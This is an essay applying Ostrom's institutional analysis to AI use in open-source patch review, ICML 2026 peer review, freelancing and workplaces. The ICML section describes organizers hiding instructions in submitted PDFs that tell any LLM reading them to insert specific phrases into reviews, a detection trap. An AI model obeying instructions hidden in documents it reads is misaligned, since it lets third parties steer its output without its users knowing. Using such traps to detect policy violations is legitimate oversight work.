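Ostrom's default conditions suggest an explanation for what has happened to open-source review, though she did not apply them to AI. A project that never limited how many patches a stranger could send was relying on the default choice condition, under which people may do anything physically possible. It didn't need a limit while the effort of writing patches kept their number down. AI reduces that effort, so strangers can send many more patches under the same default.

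The change can therefore surprise a community. Its members may look for a failed rule and find none, because the failure was in a physical condition they had never thought of as part of their institutions.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a contributor submits a patch whenever the chance of acceptance, *p*, times the benefit of acceptance, *B*, exceeds the cost of preparing it, *c*:

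*p · B > c*

An attempt is then worth making only if its chance of success is at least *c / B*. With a benefit of 10 and a cost of 5, this minimum is 50 percent. If AI cuts the cost to 0.2, the minimum falls to 2 percent. Review time per patch stays the same.

The table shows the effect on the queue in an invented example with 1,000 possible patches. Their chances of acceptance are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and each takes half an hour to review. The last row assumes that maintainers have 250 hours and choose what to read at random.

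| | Cost of 5 | Cost of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest chance worth trying | 50% | 2% |
| Submissions | 500 | 980 |
| Hours needed to review them all | 250 | 490 |
| Patches accepted if maintainers review them all | 375 | 500 |
| Patches accepted in 250 hours | 375 | 255 |

Making patches easier to write helps the project if it can find the extra reviewers, because some of the people whom the effort used to put off had good ideas. With the same reviewers as before, the project accepts about a third fewer patches.

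A long queue used to shrink on its own because it discouraged new submissions. If maintainers read only about half of what arrives, a contributor's real chance of acceptance halves. When submitting took more effort, almost nobody would have bothered at those odds. Now that it takes less, a contribution is worth submitting if it has about a 4 percent chance of acceptance once read, up from 2 percent when everything is read, so the queue stays long even though everyone can see its length.

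The model leaves out several things that could help. AI may improve patches as well as increase their number, maintainers can use it to review, and they rarely choose patches at random. Favoring contributors they know would protect the project's output at the expense of newcomers. But the time needed for review may rise rather than stay fixed. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) quotes the maintainers of the photo manager Immich, who ask people not to submit AI-generated code because it "tends to need a large amount of back-and-forth".

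### Which term each type of rule would alter

Payoff rules change the benefit or add a penalty. If contributors put down a deposit *D* that they lose when the maintainers reject the patch, they submit only if *p · B − (1 − p) · D > c*. The lowest chance of acceptance worth trying becomes *(c + D) / (B + D)*, and a deposit of 9.6 brings it back to 50 percent. A flat fee of 4.8 on every submission would do the same, but it would cost people who send good work more. Someone with a 90 percent chance of acceptance would pay 4.8 under the fee and lose 0.96 on average under the deposit.

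Choice rules can directly increase the effort a submission takes. If contributors must test and understand a patch, and that adds 2 units of effort, the lowest chance of success that makes a submission worthwhile rises from 2 percent to 22 percent. A cap on open submissions doesn't change the inequality, but someone with ten possible patches and room for three will send the three most likely to succeed.

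Aggregation rules affect both a patch's chance of acceptance and the time that review takes. If two maintainers must approve a patch and they judge independently, a contributor needs about a 14 percent chance with each of them to have a 2 percent chance overall. Review also takes longer, because every patch that passes the first reading needs a second. It takes less time if any one maintainer can close a submission at a glance.

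Boundary rules change how many people the inequality applies to. A ban also works as a penalty because it takes away the benefit of future contributions, but only for people who expected to contribute and can't easily open a new account.

Information rules affect what people believe about *p*. Publishing a project's acceptance rate might discourage people who overrate their chances, but at a cost of 0.2 it discourages only those who learn that they have almost no chance. Telling maintainers how contributors made each patch may do more good, because maintainers would no longer have to choose at random which patches to read.

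A scope rule could cap the queue at 100 open submissions, which would make *p* zero for everyone while the queue is full. Position rules don't change any term by themselves, but they let other rules treat people differently. A project could exempt "trusted contributors" from the deposit, or add to the hours available by creating a position for volunteers who sort submissions.

These effects also depend on one another. For example, if the maintainers keep the deposit, they gain by rejecting good patches. Contributors who suspect this will lower their estimate of *p* and may leave. A deposit therefore needs another rule to determine who receives the money, such as a charity, or who hears appeals.

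### What open-source projects have written down

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, provide the best evidence on which rules projects choose. They started with the 2,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars, the site's measure of popularity, among those with at least 100 recorded changes and some activity in 2026. They looked for rules about contributors' use of AI in dedicated AI policies, general guides for contributors, and instruction files for coding agents. After removing false matches by hand, they had 245 repositories with a policy. They added 36 well-known projects and organizations, such as the Linux kernel and the Apache Software Foundation, for a total of 281.

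The three researchers each classified a third of the policies on six dimensions. Two of them also independently classified the same 30 policies and agreed on 162 of 180 judgments, or 90 percent. This is reassuring, though agreement is easier to reach when many policies don't address a dimension.

| | Share of the 281 policies |
|---|---|
| Permit AI in code contributions | 76.2% |
| Encourage it | 7.1% |
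| Forbid it | 14.9% |
| Require a high level of human involvement | 67.3% |
| Require contributors to disclose AI use | 48.8% |
| State that disclosure is not required | 4.6% |
| Hold the human contributor accountable | 43.4% |
| Forbid AI in comments and discussion | 27.8% |
| Permit AI in comments and discussion | 13.9% |
| Forbid AI in reports of issues, bugs and security problems | 14.6% |
| Permit AI in such reports | 15.7% |

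Hora and colleagues found that most open source projects with an AI policy accept AI-written code on conditions, and that only 15 policies forbid AI in every kind of contribution. Press coverage and public arguments had suggested that open source was turning against AI. A high level of human involvement means contributors must review, understand or test their work, or do something similar. Three policies allow full automation.

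Projects are stricter about AI in conversation than in code. About two-thirds of the policies that mention AI in comments and discussion forbid it. The maintainers of the database DuckDB, for example, may hide comments that they believe an AI wrote. This strictness makes sense if maintainers' attention is the scarce resource, because a generated reply can take as much of it as a generated patch.

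Many projects require contributors to disclose AI use, but the rules differ enough that a contributor who follows one project's could easily break another's. Some require a note in the description of the submission and others a line in the permanent record of the change. RustPython requires a line naming the agent and the model but forbids the "Co-authored-by" line that some coding agents add automatically. The maintainers of Requests, a Python library, tell contributors to remove any label that credits an AI as co-author.

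Hora and Robbes had earlier studied 118 policies from the 1,000 most popular repositories. They found that 78 percent allowed AI, 51 percent required disclosure and 74 percent required a human in the loop. The later study reports that 83.3 percent permit or encourage AI, and concludes that the trend does not suggest a move toward restriction. But the higher figure is weak evidence that attitudes changed, because the two studies used different samples and categories. The earlier study counted policies that discourage AI, including one whose maintainers "generally do not encourage" it, while the later one counted policies that forbid it.

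These percentages leave out projects with no AI policy, which may be the largest group. Hora and colleagues found a policy in 245 of 2,000 repositories and no policy in the other 88 percent or so. Their search will have missed some, especially policies on outside websites, but most popular projects still seem to have left contributors' use of AI at the default, apart from whatever their general rules cover. In a wider search of 10,000 repositories, they found 92 dedicated policy files, 84 of which dated from 2026. This timing fits the idea that people write rules once effort stops limiting an action, but it can't confirm it, because nobody would have written an AI policy before AI was available. Older limits on submissions of any kind would be a better test.

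### The policies sorted by rule type

Hora and colleagues also recorded what projects do about "AI slop", meaning low-quality content that people produce in bulk with AI. They counted 188 countermeasures of ten kinds. The percentages below are shares of these countermeasures, not of the 281 policies. Hora and colleagues did not use Ostrom's categories, so the right-hand column is an interpretation.

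| Countermeasure | Count | Share | Rule type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the submission with little or no review | 91 | 48.4% | Choice |
| Ban or block the user | 39 | 20.8% | Boundary |
| Disallow autonomous agents | 26 | 13.8% | Boundary |
| Restrict new or external users | 9 | 4.8% | Boundary |
| Require approval before submitting | 6 | 3.2% | Aggregation |
| Add instructions addressed to agents | 4 | 2.1% | Choice |
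| Label the submission | 4 | 2.1% | Information |
| Limit the number of submissions | 3 | 1.6% | Choice |
| Stop accepting submissions | 3 | 1.6% | Boundary |
| Denounce the user publicly | 3 | 1.6% | Information |

Under this classification, 98 countermeasures are choice rules, 77 are boundary rules, seven are information rules and six are aggregation rules. None is a position, payoff or scope rule. Some could be classified differently. The terminal program Ghostty has a public list of people who submit bad AI work, which informs other projects but also blocks those people from contributing again. A ban could also be classed as a payoff rule because it punishes people, but it directly changes who takes part.

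The wider requirements show a similar pattern. Requiring human involvement and prohibiting AI-written code are both choice rules. Disclosure is an information rule, as is the requirement that people write their own comments. Making the contributor accountable comes closest to a payoff rule, since it determines who bears the consequences, though not what they are.

Most projects already have position, aggregation and scope rules, in the form of maintainers, a procedure for approving changes and automatic tests that a patch must pass. These are missing from the study because it covers only rules about AI. The lack of payoff rules is better evidence of a real gap. AI has made submissions easier to produce, but none of the ten countermeasures charges for them. The researchers noted countermeasures as they came across them, so they would probably have recorded a deposit or a review fee.

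A charge would put off students and hobbyists, and volunteers would find it hard to collect. Requiring human involvement may serve as a substitute, because a contributor who has to understand and test every change must put back some of the effort that AI removed. About two-thirds of the policies take this approach, but it works only if contributors comply, and maintainers can rarely see them do so.

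Closing submissions unread saves time but also rejects useful work. In the invented example, cheap AI brought in 480 extra submissions. If a maintainer could recognize these and close each in a minute, they would take eight hours instead of 240, but about 125 of them would have passed review. Hora and colleagues likewise warn that such measures may discourage legitimate contributors, and say it is unclear whether bans and closing off submissions are good for a project in the long run.

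They also describe autonomous agents as "largely forbidden". Only 26 countermeasures across the 281 policies prohibit such agents outright. The description is fairer if it includes the 189 policies that demand a high level of human involvement, which an unsupervised agent can't satisfy. Whether such an agent may submit then depends on how maintainers interpret a rule about people.

Several projects combine rules with some care. The maintainers of Deno, a tool for running JavaScript programs, require contributors to disclose AI use and promise not to penalize it, but reject submissions that they suspect of hiding it. Without the promise, honest contributors would have a reason to hide their AI use. When a submission seems to have no human behind it, the maintainers of Vitest, a testing tool, label it "maybe automated" and close it after three days unless a person responds. The label alone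 would save no time, but the deadline removes unanswered submissions from the queue.

### Turning a set of rules into a game

Such combinations soon become difficult to work out by hand. Montes, Osman and Sierra (2022) built the Action Situation Language, a computer language for the task, so that a group could see what a proposed rule would lead to before adopting it. *A Computational Model of Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development Framework (Extended Abstract)* (2023) describes the language briefly.

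The analyst writes three files, one for each group of external conditions in the IAD framework. The first lists the participants and their attributes. The second describes the physical setting, including the starting state and when the interaction ends. The third contains the rules, each in the form "if this condition holds, this follows". Each rule has a priority number. Rules with priority zero are the defaults, and a rule with a higher number overrides them if they conflict. The analyst can therefore test a reform by adding a rule, without rewriting the old ones.

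A program then builds a game in the form of a branching tree:

1. It applies the boundary rules to find out who takes part.
2. It applies the position rules to give each participant a role.
3. It sets up the starting conditions.
4. It applies the choice rules to find the actions open to each role, and adds a branch for each combination.
5. It applies the *control rules*, which state what each combination of actions leads to and with what probability.
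6. It repeats the last two steps until every branch reaches an end.

To predict which of the tree's possible endings will occur, the analyst has to assume something about how people decide. One option is to assume they reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. The equilibrium gives a probability for each ending, and the analyst can then score the endings for efficiency or fairness and compare one set of rules with another.

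Montes and colleagues test the language on an example from Ostrom's work, in which two fishers, Alice and Bob, compete for two fishing spots. Under the default rules, each may go to either spot. If they meet, each decides whether to stay or leave, and if they make the same choice they end up fighting. The winner is random, with better odds for the stronger fisher. They fight about half the time. Adding a rule that gives a spot to whoever arrives first ends the violence, but the fishers still race for the better spot. Another rule appoints one of them at random to announce a spot and gives that fisher priority there. This ends both the violence and the race.

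Ostrom's defaults apply to any situation without anyone writing them down, but in the Action Situation Language the analyst must write the defaults for each case. For example, if the analyst leaves out a contributor's ability to open another account, bans will work perfectly in the resulting game.

The language has four types of rule instead of seven. Boundary, position and choice rules carry over. Control rules partly replace aggregation rules, because they determine how separate actions combine, but payoff and scope rules have no separate type. Montes and colleagues leave three things for later work: information rules, boundary and position rules that change during play, and links between action situations.

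These are serious gaps for open-source review. An analyst could easily model a cap on submissions as a choice rule with a high priority, but almost half of the policies contain a disclosure requirement, which is an information rule, and the language as published has no type for it. A ban that takes effect after a bad submission would need a boundary rule that changes during play. The tree also grows fast. If 20 contributors decide at the same moment whether to submit, the first round alone has more than a million combinations, so the method suits a test case with two or three contributors better than the queue of a popular project.

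## Written rules and the rules people follow

The players in such a game cannot break its rules, because the program offers them only the moves that the rules allow. Ostrom points out that in real life people can always break a rule, at some risk of being caught and punished. If that risk is low, one person's cheating shows others that they can cheat too. A game based on a project's published AI policy may therefore predict how contributors would behave if they followed the policy, but reveal little about how the project's actual contributors behave.

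### What people would cite to justify themselves

IAD starts from *rules-in-use*, or working rules, which are the rules participants would cite to justify their actions to one another. *Rules-in-form* are the rules in written laws, policies or guidelines. A written rule can also be a rule-in-use, but Ostrom notes that many written statements have the form of a rule even though participants don't know them and the statements don't change how they behave.

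Ostrom's test depends on how people justify their actions, which can differ from what they usually do. Suppose a maintainer asks two programmers why they left out a required note about AI use. One replies that nobody on the project bothers with the note for small fixes, and the maintainer accepts this. The other apologizes and adds the note. The first exchange is evidence that the working rule differs from the written one. The second suggests that the written rule is in use and that the programmer broke it.

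A rule also needs a shared meaning. Ostrom asks whether office workers who must be at their desks for a set number of hours are following the rule if they spend the time daydreaming about a vacation. She adds that new technology can unsettle a shared meaning. "Write your own review" was clear when the main alternative was getting a colleague to write it. It is less clear to someone who makes notes on a paper and has an AI model turn them into paragraphs.

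### How written law relates to working rules

Ostrom wrote little about how a law becomes a working rule. Cole (2017), in *Laws, norms, and the Institutional Analysis and Development framework*, tries to fill this gap by describing three possible relations between laws and working rules. The right-hand column extends them to AI delegation with invented cases.

| Relation | Cole's example | A possible case with AI |
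|---|---|---|
| The written rule is the working rule | Nobody under 35 can serve as US president | A coding agent cannot release software until an employee approves |
| The written rule and a social norm together make the working rule | American drivers commonly go about five miles per hour over the posted limit | Contributors must disclose all AI use, but everyone takes this to exclude autocomplete |
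| The written rule has no evident bearing on the working rule | Neighbors in Shasta County, California, shared the cost of fencing cattle without knowing what the law required | A company has an AI policy that its staff have never seen |

A rule can matter even if most people break it. Drivers who follow the norm of going five miles per hour over the speed limit still need to know the limit, and a court will still uphold a ticket for going three over. Similarly, if contributors ignore part of a project's disclosure rule, the project could still change what they disclose by rewording the rest.

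Cole warns against treating written rules as irrelevant, and prefers the term "working rules" because some scholars use "rules-in-use" to imply that written rules don't count. Ostrom did not hold that view. Cole points out that she took nearly all the examples of her rule types from formal law. Informal rules are not necessarily better than formal ones. After the American Civil War, racist norms in the South defeated constitutional guarantees of equal rights for generations, and it took court decisions and federal laws to weaken those norms.

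Cole's three relations are ranges on a continuum, and he leaves the question of how common each one is to future research. He also concedes that no objective point marks when a rule is enforced so rarely that it stops being a rule. Two analysts could therefore classify the same neglected AI policy differently without either being wrong.

### The grammar of institutions

Crawford and Ostrom's *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995) offers a more precise way to examine a written policy. It divides institutional statements into rules, norms and shared strategies, according to which of five components each contains.

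The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main conferences in AI research, published a policy for its 2026 meeting on how reviewers may use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. For some reviewers, the policy reads: "Use of LLMs in any stage of reviewing is strictly prohibited". We can use this sentence as a practice example.

| Component | What it specifies | In the ICML sentence |
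|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Whom the statement applies to | Reviewers under this policy |
| Deontic | May, must or must not | Must not |
| Aim | The action or outcome | Use an LLM |
| Conditions | When and where | At any stage of reviewing |
| Or else | The consequence of a violation | Nothing |

A rule has all five components. A norm, such as a sign on an office microwave telling people to clean up their own mess, lacks the "or else". A shared strategy also lacks the deontic. In Ostrom's example, when a phone call drops, the person who made the call calls back.

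By itself, then, the ICML sentence is a norm, however strict it sounds. The "or else" comes further down the same page, where ICML warns that the organizers may reject a reviewer's own submissions for violations. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, this can apply to every paper on which the reviewer is an author, regardless of merit. Together, these passages form a complete written rule.

Ostrom asks for more than a written threat. An "or else" exists only if it meets three conditions:

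- A group with the authority to do so has decided what the consequence will be.
- Another rule or norm allows or requires someone to impose it.
- A rule or norm gives someone responsibility for monitoring.

She represents the pull of a norm as an addition to people's payoffs, which covers guilt, pride and reputation. In a simplified version of her model, a reviewer obeys a ban if

*δ + q · f > B*

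where *δ* is the value the reviewer places on obeying for its own sake or for the sake of reputation, *q* is the chance of detection and punishment, *f* is the loss from the punishment, and *B* is the benefit of breaking the ban. If nobody monitors, *q* is zero and the condition becomes *δ > B*, which is the condition for obeying a norm. An unmonitored rule therefore works only as well as a norm would.

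AI delegation raises *B*, the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose using a prohibited model would save a reviewer six hours, and the punishment, losing a paper, would be as bad as losing 200 hours. With a 2 percent chance of punishment, the expected loss is four hours, so the reviewer obeys only if *δ*, the value of any other reasons to obey, is worth more than two hours. At 5 percent, the expected loss is ten hours, which exceeds the six hours saved, so the reviewer obeys even if *δ* is zero.

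In university policies, the "or else" can easily get separated from the rest of a rule. In *Wording Matters*, Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied 694 documents from 101 American universities. They found requirements to disclose AI use at 96 universities and warnings of academic penalties at 87, but a disclosure requirement does not by itself specify whether failing to disclose is a violation. The median university had six documents about AI, so a student who has read only one could miss the penalty and reasonably mistake a rule for a norm.

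Mehreen and colleagues also interviewed 20 students and 20 instructors, and found that calling undeclared AI text academic dishonesty could lead students to hide their use of AI, while telling them that they are accountable for errors in AI output could make them more open about it. The study collected accounts of how people react to wording and did not observe their behavior. But the accounts suggest that a university that wants honest disclosure should be careful about threatening penalties for undeclared use.

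### The ICML 2026 review policies

ICML set a severe penalty for breaking its ban on LLM use in reviewing, and then enforced it. The organizers had surveyed researchers twice in November 2025 and concluded that the community was divided over AI in reviewing, so they adopted two policies. The conservative policy was the ban, with an exception for inadvertent use through tools such as search engines and spell checkers. The permissive policy let reviewers use an LLM to help them understand a paper and to polish their reviews, but not to judge the paper or write the review.

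Reviewers said which policy they preferred, and authors said whether they required the conservative one (the ban). Papers whose authors required the ban went only to reviewers under it, while other papers could have reviewers under either policy. Authors who required the ban also had to be willing to follow it when they reviewed. According to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organizers in the end placed people under the ban only if they had chosen it or had said that either policy was fine.

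The ICML case is close to a best case for compliance because the reviewers had explicitly agreed to the rules. Ostrom argues that people who take part in an activity voluntarily must find most of its rules appropriate, or enforcement becomes too expensive.

To check compliance, the organizers put hidden instructions in each submitted PDF, telling any LLM that read it to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, and a person checked every review that the method flagged. The results were as follows:

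- The organizers flagged and removed 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who were under the ban.
- They rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of all submissions. These belonged to 398 of the flagged reviewers, who were reviewing because ICML requires each paper to nominate a reviewer in return for its own reviews.
- They removed 51 reviewers from the pool and deleted all their reviews, because more than half of each person's reviews had been flagged.

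Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban at one in 10,000. That figure doesn't account for violations the method missed. They caution that it may have caught only some of the most careless use, so 795 is best read as a minimum.

They describe the flagged reviews as about 1 percent of all reviews. This understates how often reviewers broke the ban, because the total includes reviews written under the permissive policy, and the organizers did not act on those. If half of all reviews had been under the ban, for example, about 2 percent of those would have been flagged.

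A later survey of reviewers, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026), with 1,486 anonymous responses, suggests that violations were much more common. Among reviewers under the ban, 22.5 percent said they had used an LLM anyway. Among those under the permissive policy, 36.5 percent reported at least one use that it explicitly disallowed. People who answer such a survey may differ from those who don't, and the survey counts both a quick question to a chatbot and a review written entirely by an LLM. Even with these limitations, the gap between these figures and the flagged share is large enough to take seriously.

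The organizers randomly assigned the policies for a subset of papers and reviewers. The policy had almost no effect on scores or final decisions, though reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5 to 7 percent longer. Because the experiment compared two policies and many reviewers did not follow theirs, the result is limited evidence that LLMs are harmless in reviewing. It also doesn't address the objection some authors have to anyone feeding their unpublished work to an LLM.

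Some of the reviewers whom the organizers caught breaking the ban wrote to them, acknowledged the violation and accepted responsibility. By Ostrom's test for a rule-in-use, that is good evidence that they recognized the ban as a rule and broke it. The organizers made no judgment about the intentions of the others. Confusion over which policy applied would excuse few of them, because the permissive policy also forbade having an LLM write the review.

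The penalty was harsh for a first offense. Ostrom describes drunk-driving laws that start with lighter penalties and raise them for repeat offenders, whereas a single flagged review could get an ICML reviewer's paper rejected. That would also penalize the paper's co-authors, who may have known nothing about the review. But reviewers at next year's meeting will have much more reason to believe that the rule will be enforced.

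### Misread policies and unknown ones

The ICML ban was short, and every reviewer it covered had agreed to it. Many people who delegate work to AI have much less guidance. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied freelancers who find work through online platforms in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*. They interviewed 41 workers, surveyed another 100, and asked 145 clients about their expectations and AI policies. They then showed the clients' policies to 100 new workers and asked what each policy allowed.

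The workers often misjudged the policies, thinking that restrictive ones allowed more than the clients intended and that permissive ones allowed less. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since anyone who misreads a complete ban can only err by thinking it allows too much. But the workers overestimated what was allowed by a larger margin when a policy permitted AI for "minor tasks", where they could have erred in either direction. For instance, workers tended to call drafting an email minor, while clients considered it major if the email was going to a customer. Some clients' "no AI" policies allowed AI for drafting or administrative work, so even a careful reader could have misunderstood them.

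Clients and workers also disagreed about disclosure. About 26 percent of clients expected workers to disclose AI use without being asked, but only about 9 percent of workers said they would. Many workers assumed that clients could tell anyway. One took a client's silence as "a silent 'yes'", and another took a large order of spreadsheet tasks with a short deadline as permission to use AI. These inferences are not quite rules-in-use between worker and client, because the clients had not agreed to them and might not accept them as a justification.

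The workers generally planned to act on the policies as they understood them. This is encouraging, but people can easily say so in a survey and not follow through. The worker quoted in the study's title thought the benefits of using AI far outweighed the risk of upsetting the occasional client who opposed it.

*Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) describes a software company where most people asked about policies on AI tools and data did not know of any. Verì, an employee of the company, interviewed members of eleven teams between July and September 2026. Of the 65 people he asked about policies, 41 were not aware of any, 18 knew of one but were unclear on the details, and six said they knew the policy and followed it. The first two groups made up 91 percent of those asked. Frequent users were hardly better informed. Of the 36 who used AI most, 31 were unaware or unclear.

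These answers don't show whether the company had a policy or whether anyone broke it. The questionnaire also had no option for people who knew the policy and ignored it. Because a colleague was asking the questions, such people may have preferred to say they were unclear on the details. The sample was people who were available and willing to talk, so the 91 percent may not hold for the whole company, let alone for other companies.

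### Evasion, misunderstanding and absence

All three studies found a gap between the rules and what people did or knew, but the gaps have different causes. The table lists a remedy for each cause.

| | Evasion | Misunderstanding | No known rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the person might say if asked** | I knew it wasn't allowed | I thought this was allowed | Nobody told me anything |
| **Closest evidence** | ICML reviewers who admitted breaking the ban | Freelancers who misjudged "minor tasks" | Software staff who knew of no policy |
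| **Remedy** | Raise the chance of detection, or reduce the benefit of cheating | Give examples of what is and isn't allowed | Write a rule, or tell people about the existing one |

The wrong remedy can be wasteful or unfair. A clearer ban would have done little for reviewers who already understood it, and better detection would mostly punish freelancers who were trying to comply. Hwang and colleagues recommend that clients list permitted and prohibited uses side by side and say what a disclosure should contain. They also found that workers who had already seen explicit AI policies interpreted new ones more accurately, so some of the misunderstanding may fade with experience.

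The third column covers two situations. If the software company has no policy, someone has to write one. If its policy never reached the staff, another document won't help unless the company finds a better way to tell people about it. Teams can have working rules even when they don't know of any policy. A team might keep customer data out of chatbots simply because everyone would be appalled if someone pasted it in.

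Even when a policy is detailed, it can be hard to tell whether people misunderstood it or knowingly broke it. ICML's permissive policy allows reviewers to use an LLM "to help understand the paper", and its main list of forbidden uses does not mention summaries. But a list of examples in the appendix forbids asking an LLM to summarize the paper. A reviewer who had read only the main text could break this rule in good faith. Some of the 36.5 percent who reported a disallowed use may have done so, while others may have knowingly broken the policy. Treating them all as cheats could punish some reviewers for ICML's unclear drafting.

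### What surveys miss and what activity logs add

Ostrom thought that a structured survey could not reliably identify rules-in-use. Many are unwritten, and the people who follow them may not think of them as rules. A fisher who never sets nets near a neighbor's might consider this common sense and not mention it in a survey about rules. People may also be reluctant to tell a stranger about practices that conflict with the law.

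Ostrom recommended spending time at a site and learning to ask nonthreatening questions about particular situations. She describes an international forest research program that took this approach. Its researchers held several discussions with forest users, then discussed among themselves how to record what they had learned. This method is slow and expensive, and it makes large samples difficult.

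Her objection affects some of the AI studies more than others. Verì's questionnaire is a reasonable way to find out whether staff know of a written policy, but it is poorly suited to learning what the teams consider acceptable. Dudík's survey avoids some of the problem because it measures behavior against a written policy. The long interviews by Hwang and colleagues come closest to what Ostrom had in mind, and they revealed the unwritten idea that a tight deadline gives permission.

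AI delegation produces evidence that Ostrom's fieldworkers rarely had. Much of what a person does during a task leaves no trace, but an AI agent's software can record the instructions it received, the files it changed, the commands it ran and the approvals it requested. A researcher with access to these logs could use them, instead of people's memories, to check how often people follow a written rule. For example, a company may require an employee to review every change that an agent makes. If the log records employees approving 500-line changes within three seconds, the working rule probably requires only that someone click "approve".

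Logs would be especially useful where people don't know what their tools do, because surveys can't get that information from them. Verì asked ten people whether their AI tools carried out actions and whether a human had to approve those actions first, and four were unsure.

The main weakness of logs is that they record actions, while Ostrom's definition depends on justifications. An undisclosed use of AI looks the same in a log whether the person was evading a rule, misunderstood it or had never heard of it. If asked why it acted, the agent might fluently cite the written policy, but this would not show what reasons the people it works with accept. Logs also miss work that people do outside the recorded system. They usually belong to the company or user running the agent, so an open-source maintainer who most needs to know how a patch came about may never see them.

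Delegation may also change the working rules. A new employee learns unwritten rules by watching colleagues and occasionally by breaking a rule and annoying them. An agent will not reliably follow a rule that exists only as a habit in one office unless someone puts it in the agent's instructions or the agent can infer it from its records. Writing these instructions could make people state rules they had never put into words. If they forget one, the agent may break it many times before anyone realizes it was a rule.

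A good study would probably combine logs with conversation. A researcher could find a point where the log departs from the written policy, show it to the people involved and ask what was going on. Ostrom recommended specific questions like this, which are easier to answer than general questions about rules. The question would stay nonthreatening only if the employer could not use the answers to punish anyone. An organization that uses the same logs to catch violations will have trouble persuading its staff that their answers won't be used this way.

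## The three levels of rule-making and the speed of AI

Suppose a company's logs show that employees approve an AI agent's changes without reading them. The managers could reprimand the employees, limit how much an agent may change at once, or let a staff committee write the review policy from now on. In IAD, these responses belong to different levels because the first applies a rule, the second changes a rule, and the third changes who makes the rules.

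### Acting within rules and changing them

At the *operational level*, people act within existing rules and directly affect the world. At the *collective-choice level*, they make the rules for operational situations. At the *constitutional level*, they decide who may take part in making those rules and by what procedure. Decisions at one level become rules at the level below. The right-hand column extends the scheme to a software project.

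| Level | What people decide | In a software project |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | What to do under the current rules | A contributor submits a patch and a maintainer closes it |
| Collective-choice | What the operational rules will be | The maintainers require contributors to disclose AI use |
| Constitutional | Who makes the rules, and how | An elected board replaces the founder as the author of project policy |

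"Constitutional" need not refer to a country. McGinnis uses the term *micro-constitutional choice* to stress that even very small groups make such decisions.

The levels classify decisions rather than people. In Ostrom's example, a boss asks an employee, "How about changing the way we do X?" They discuss options and agree on a better way. They had been working under established rules, but in this conversation they are making rules for their future work, so they have moved to a collective-choice situation, perhaps without noticing.

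AI delegation can make a move between levels even easier to miss. Some software teams keep a shared file of instructions that all their coding agents read. If a programmer tells her own agent to stop asking permission before it deletes old test data, she is making an operational choice. If she adds the same line to the shared file, she has changed a rule for everyone's agents. Either change takes ten seconds, and her colleagues may see the second as routine maintenance.

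### Moving a dispute to another level

People who expect to lose at one level can take the question to another. McGinnis calls this *level-shifting* or forum-shopping. For example, a contributor whose AI-written patch was rejected could keep the dispute at the operational level by arguing that the patch met the project's policy. The contributor could also ask the maintainers to change the policy, or campaign to have contributors elect the people who write it.

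A procedure used at one level of rule-making can also be used at another. *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers of the programming language Python replaced their single leader with an elected board. The developers collected proposals for the new system through the procedure they already used for technical changes to the language.

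McGinnis expects people to cooperate more when they decide broader questions, because they are less concerned with the immediate effects on their own interests. A maintainer and a contributor fighting over one patch might still agree on how to settle such fights in future. Rapid change could weaken this effect. If a project rewrites its AI policy every few months, participants can work out which pending submissions each version would let in.

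### The argument that AI outpaces rule-making

In Ostrom's terms, the common worry that AI moves too fast for institutions rests on three premises:

1. People change what they do with AI faster than groups revise the operational rules.
2. Groups change their higher-level rules more slowly still.
3. Damage to the shared resource accumulates in the meantime.

Evidence that models are improving does not establish the first premise, which is about behavior. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of society's transformation will be limited more by how quickly people and organizations change. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that in safety-critical areas the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. If a hospital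 takes years to adopt a system, it can use that time to write rules for it.

This reply works well for hospitals but less well for AI systems that individuals control. A hobbyist can run an agent overnight without anyone's approval, but the project that receives its patches still needs people to read them. That reading is the slow human step Kapoor and colleagues have in mind, and here it is also the shared resource. It delays the benefits of AI-written code, as they would predict, but it is also where the damage occurs.

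Kapoor and colleagues don't treat such bottlenecks as fixed. They respond to the point that clinical trials will slow the arrival of AI-designed drugs by asking whether drug testing could be faster. We can also ask whether rule-making could be faster, and it helps to know how often groups already change their rules.

### How often three software projects changed their rules

Qiu, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *From Collaboration to Regulation*, studied PyTorch, TensorFlow and Paddle, three large open-source projects for building neural networks. They collected 109 documents and sorted the rules in them into 17 themes under Ostrom's seven rule types. They then read all 1,754 commits, or recorded changes, in the documents' histories. Many commits only reworded or moved text, or updated technical details. After leaving those out and removing duplicates, they had 265 substantive changes.

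Nearly half of these, 120, refined how people carry out an existing activity. PyTorch, for example, began to expect reviewers who had formally requested changes to look again within 24 hours of the author's response. The projects most often revised what Qiu and colleagues call operational themes, such as what a submission must describe and what standards code must meet. Structural themes, such as how someone becomes a maintainer, generally entered the documents later and changed less. PyTorch changed its roles only a few times, mostly around events such as joining the Linux Foundation in 2022.

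This seems to support the second premise, but Qiu and colleagues use "operational" differently from Ostrom. They apply it to rules about routine contributions, whereas Ostrom's operational level is where people act under rules. In her framework, writing a rule about contributions is already collective choice. The structural themes overlap only partly with constitutional rules. A rule about becoming a maintainer is constitutional if maintainers write the policies, but may be an ordinary boundary rule if they only review code.

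A group that rarely changes a rule may still be able to change it quickly. For example, a project may keep the same rules about roles for years because they work. The dates in governance documents can also mislead, because people sometimes write down a practice long after it began. PyTorch's governance document, added in 2019, described a structure that seems to have been operating already.

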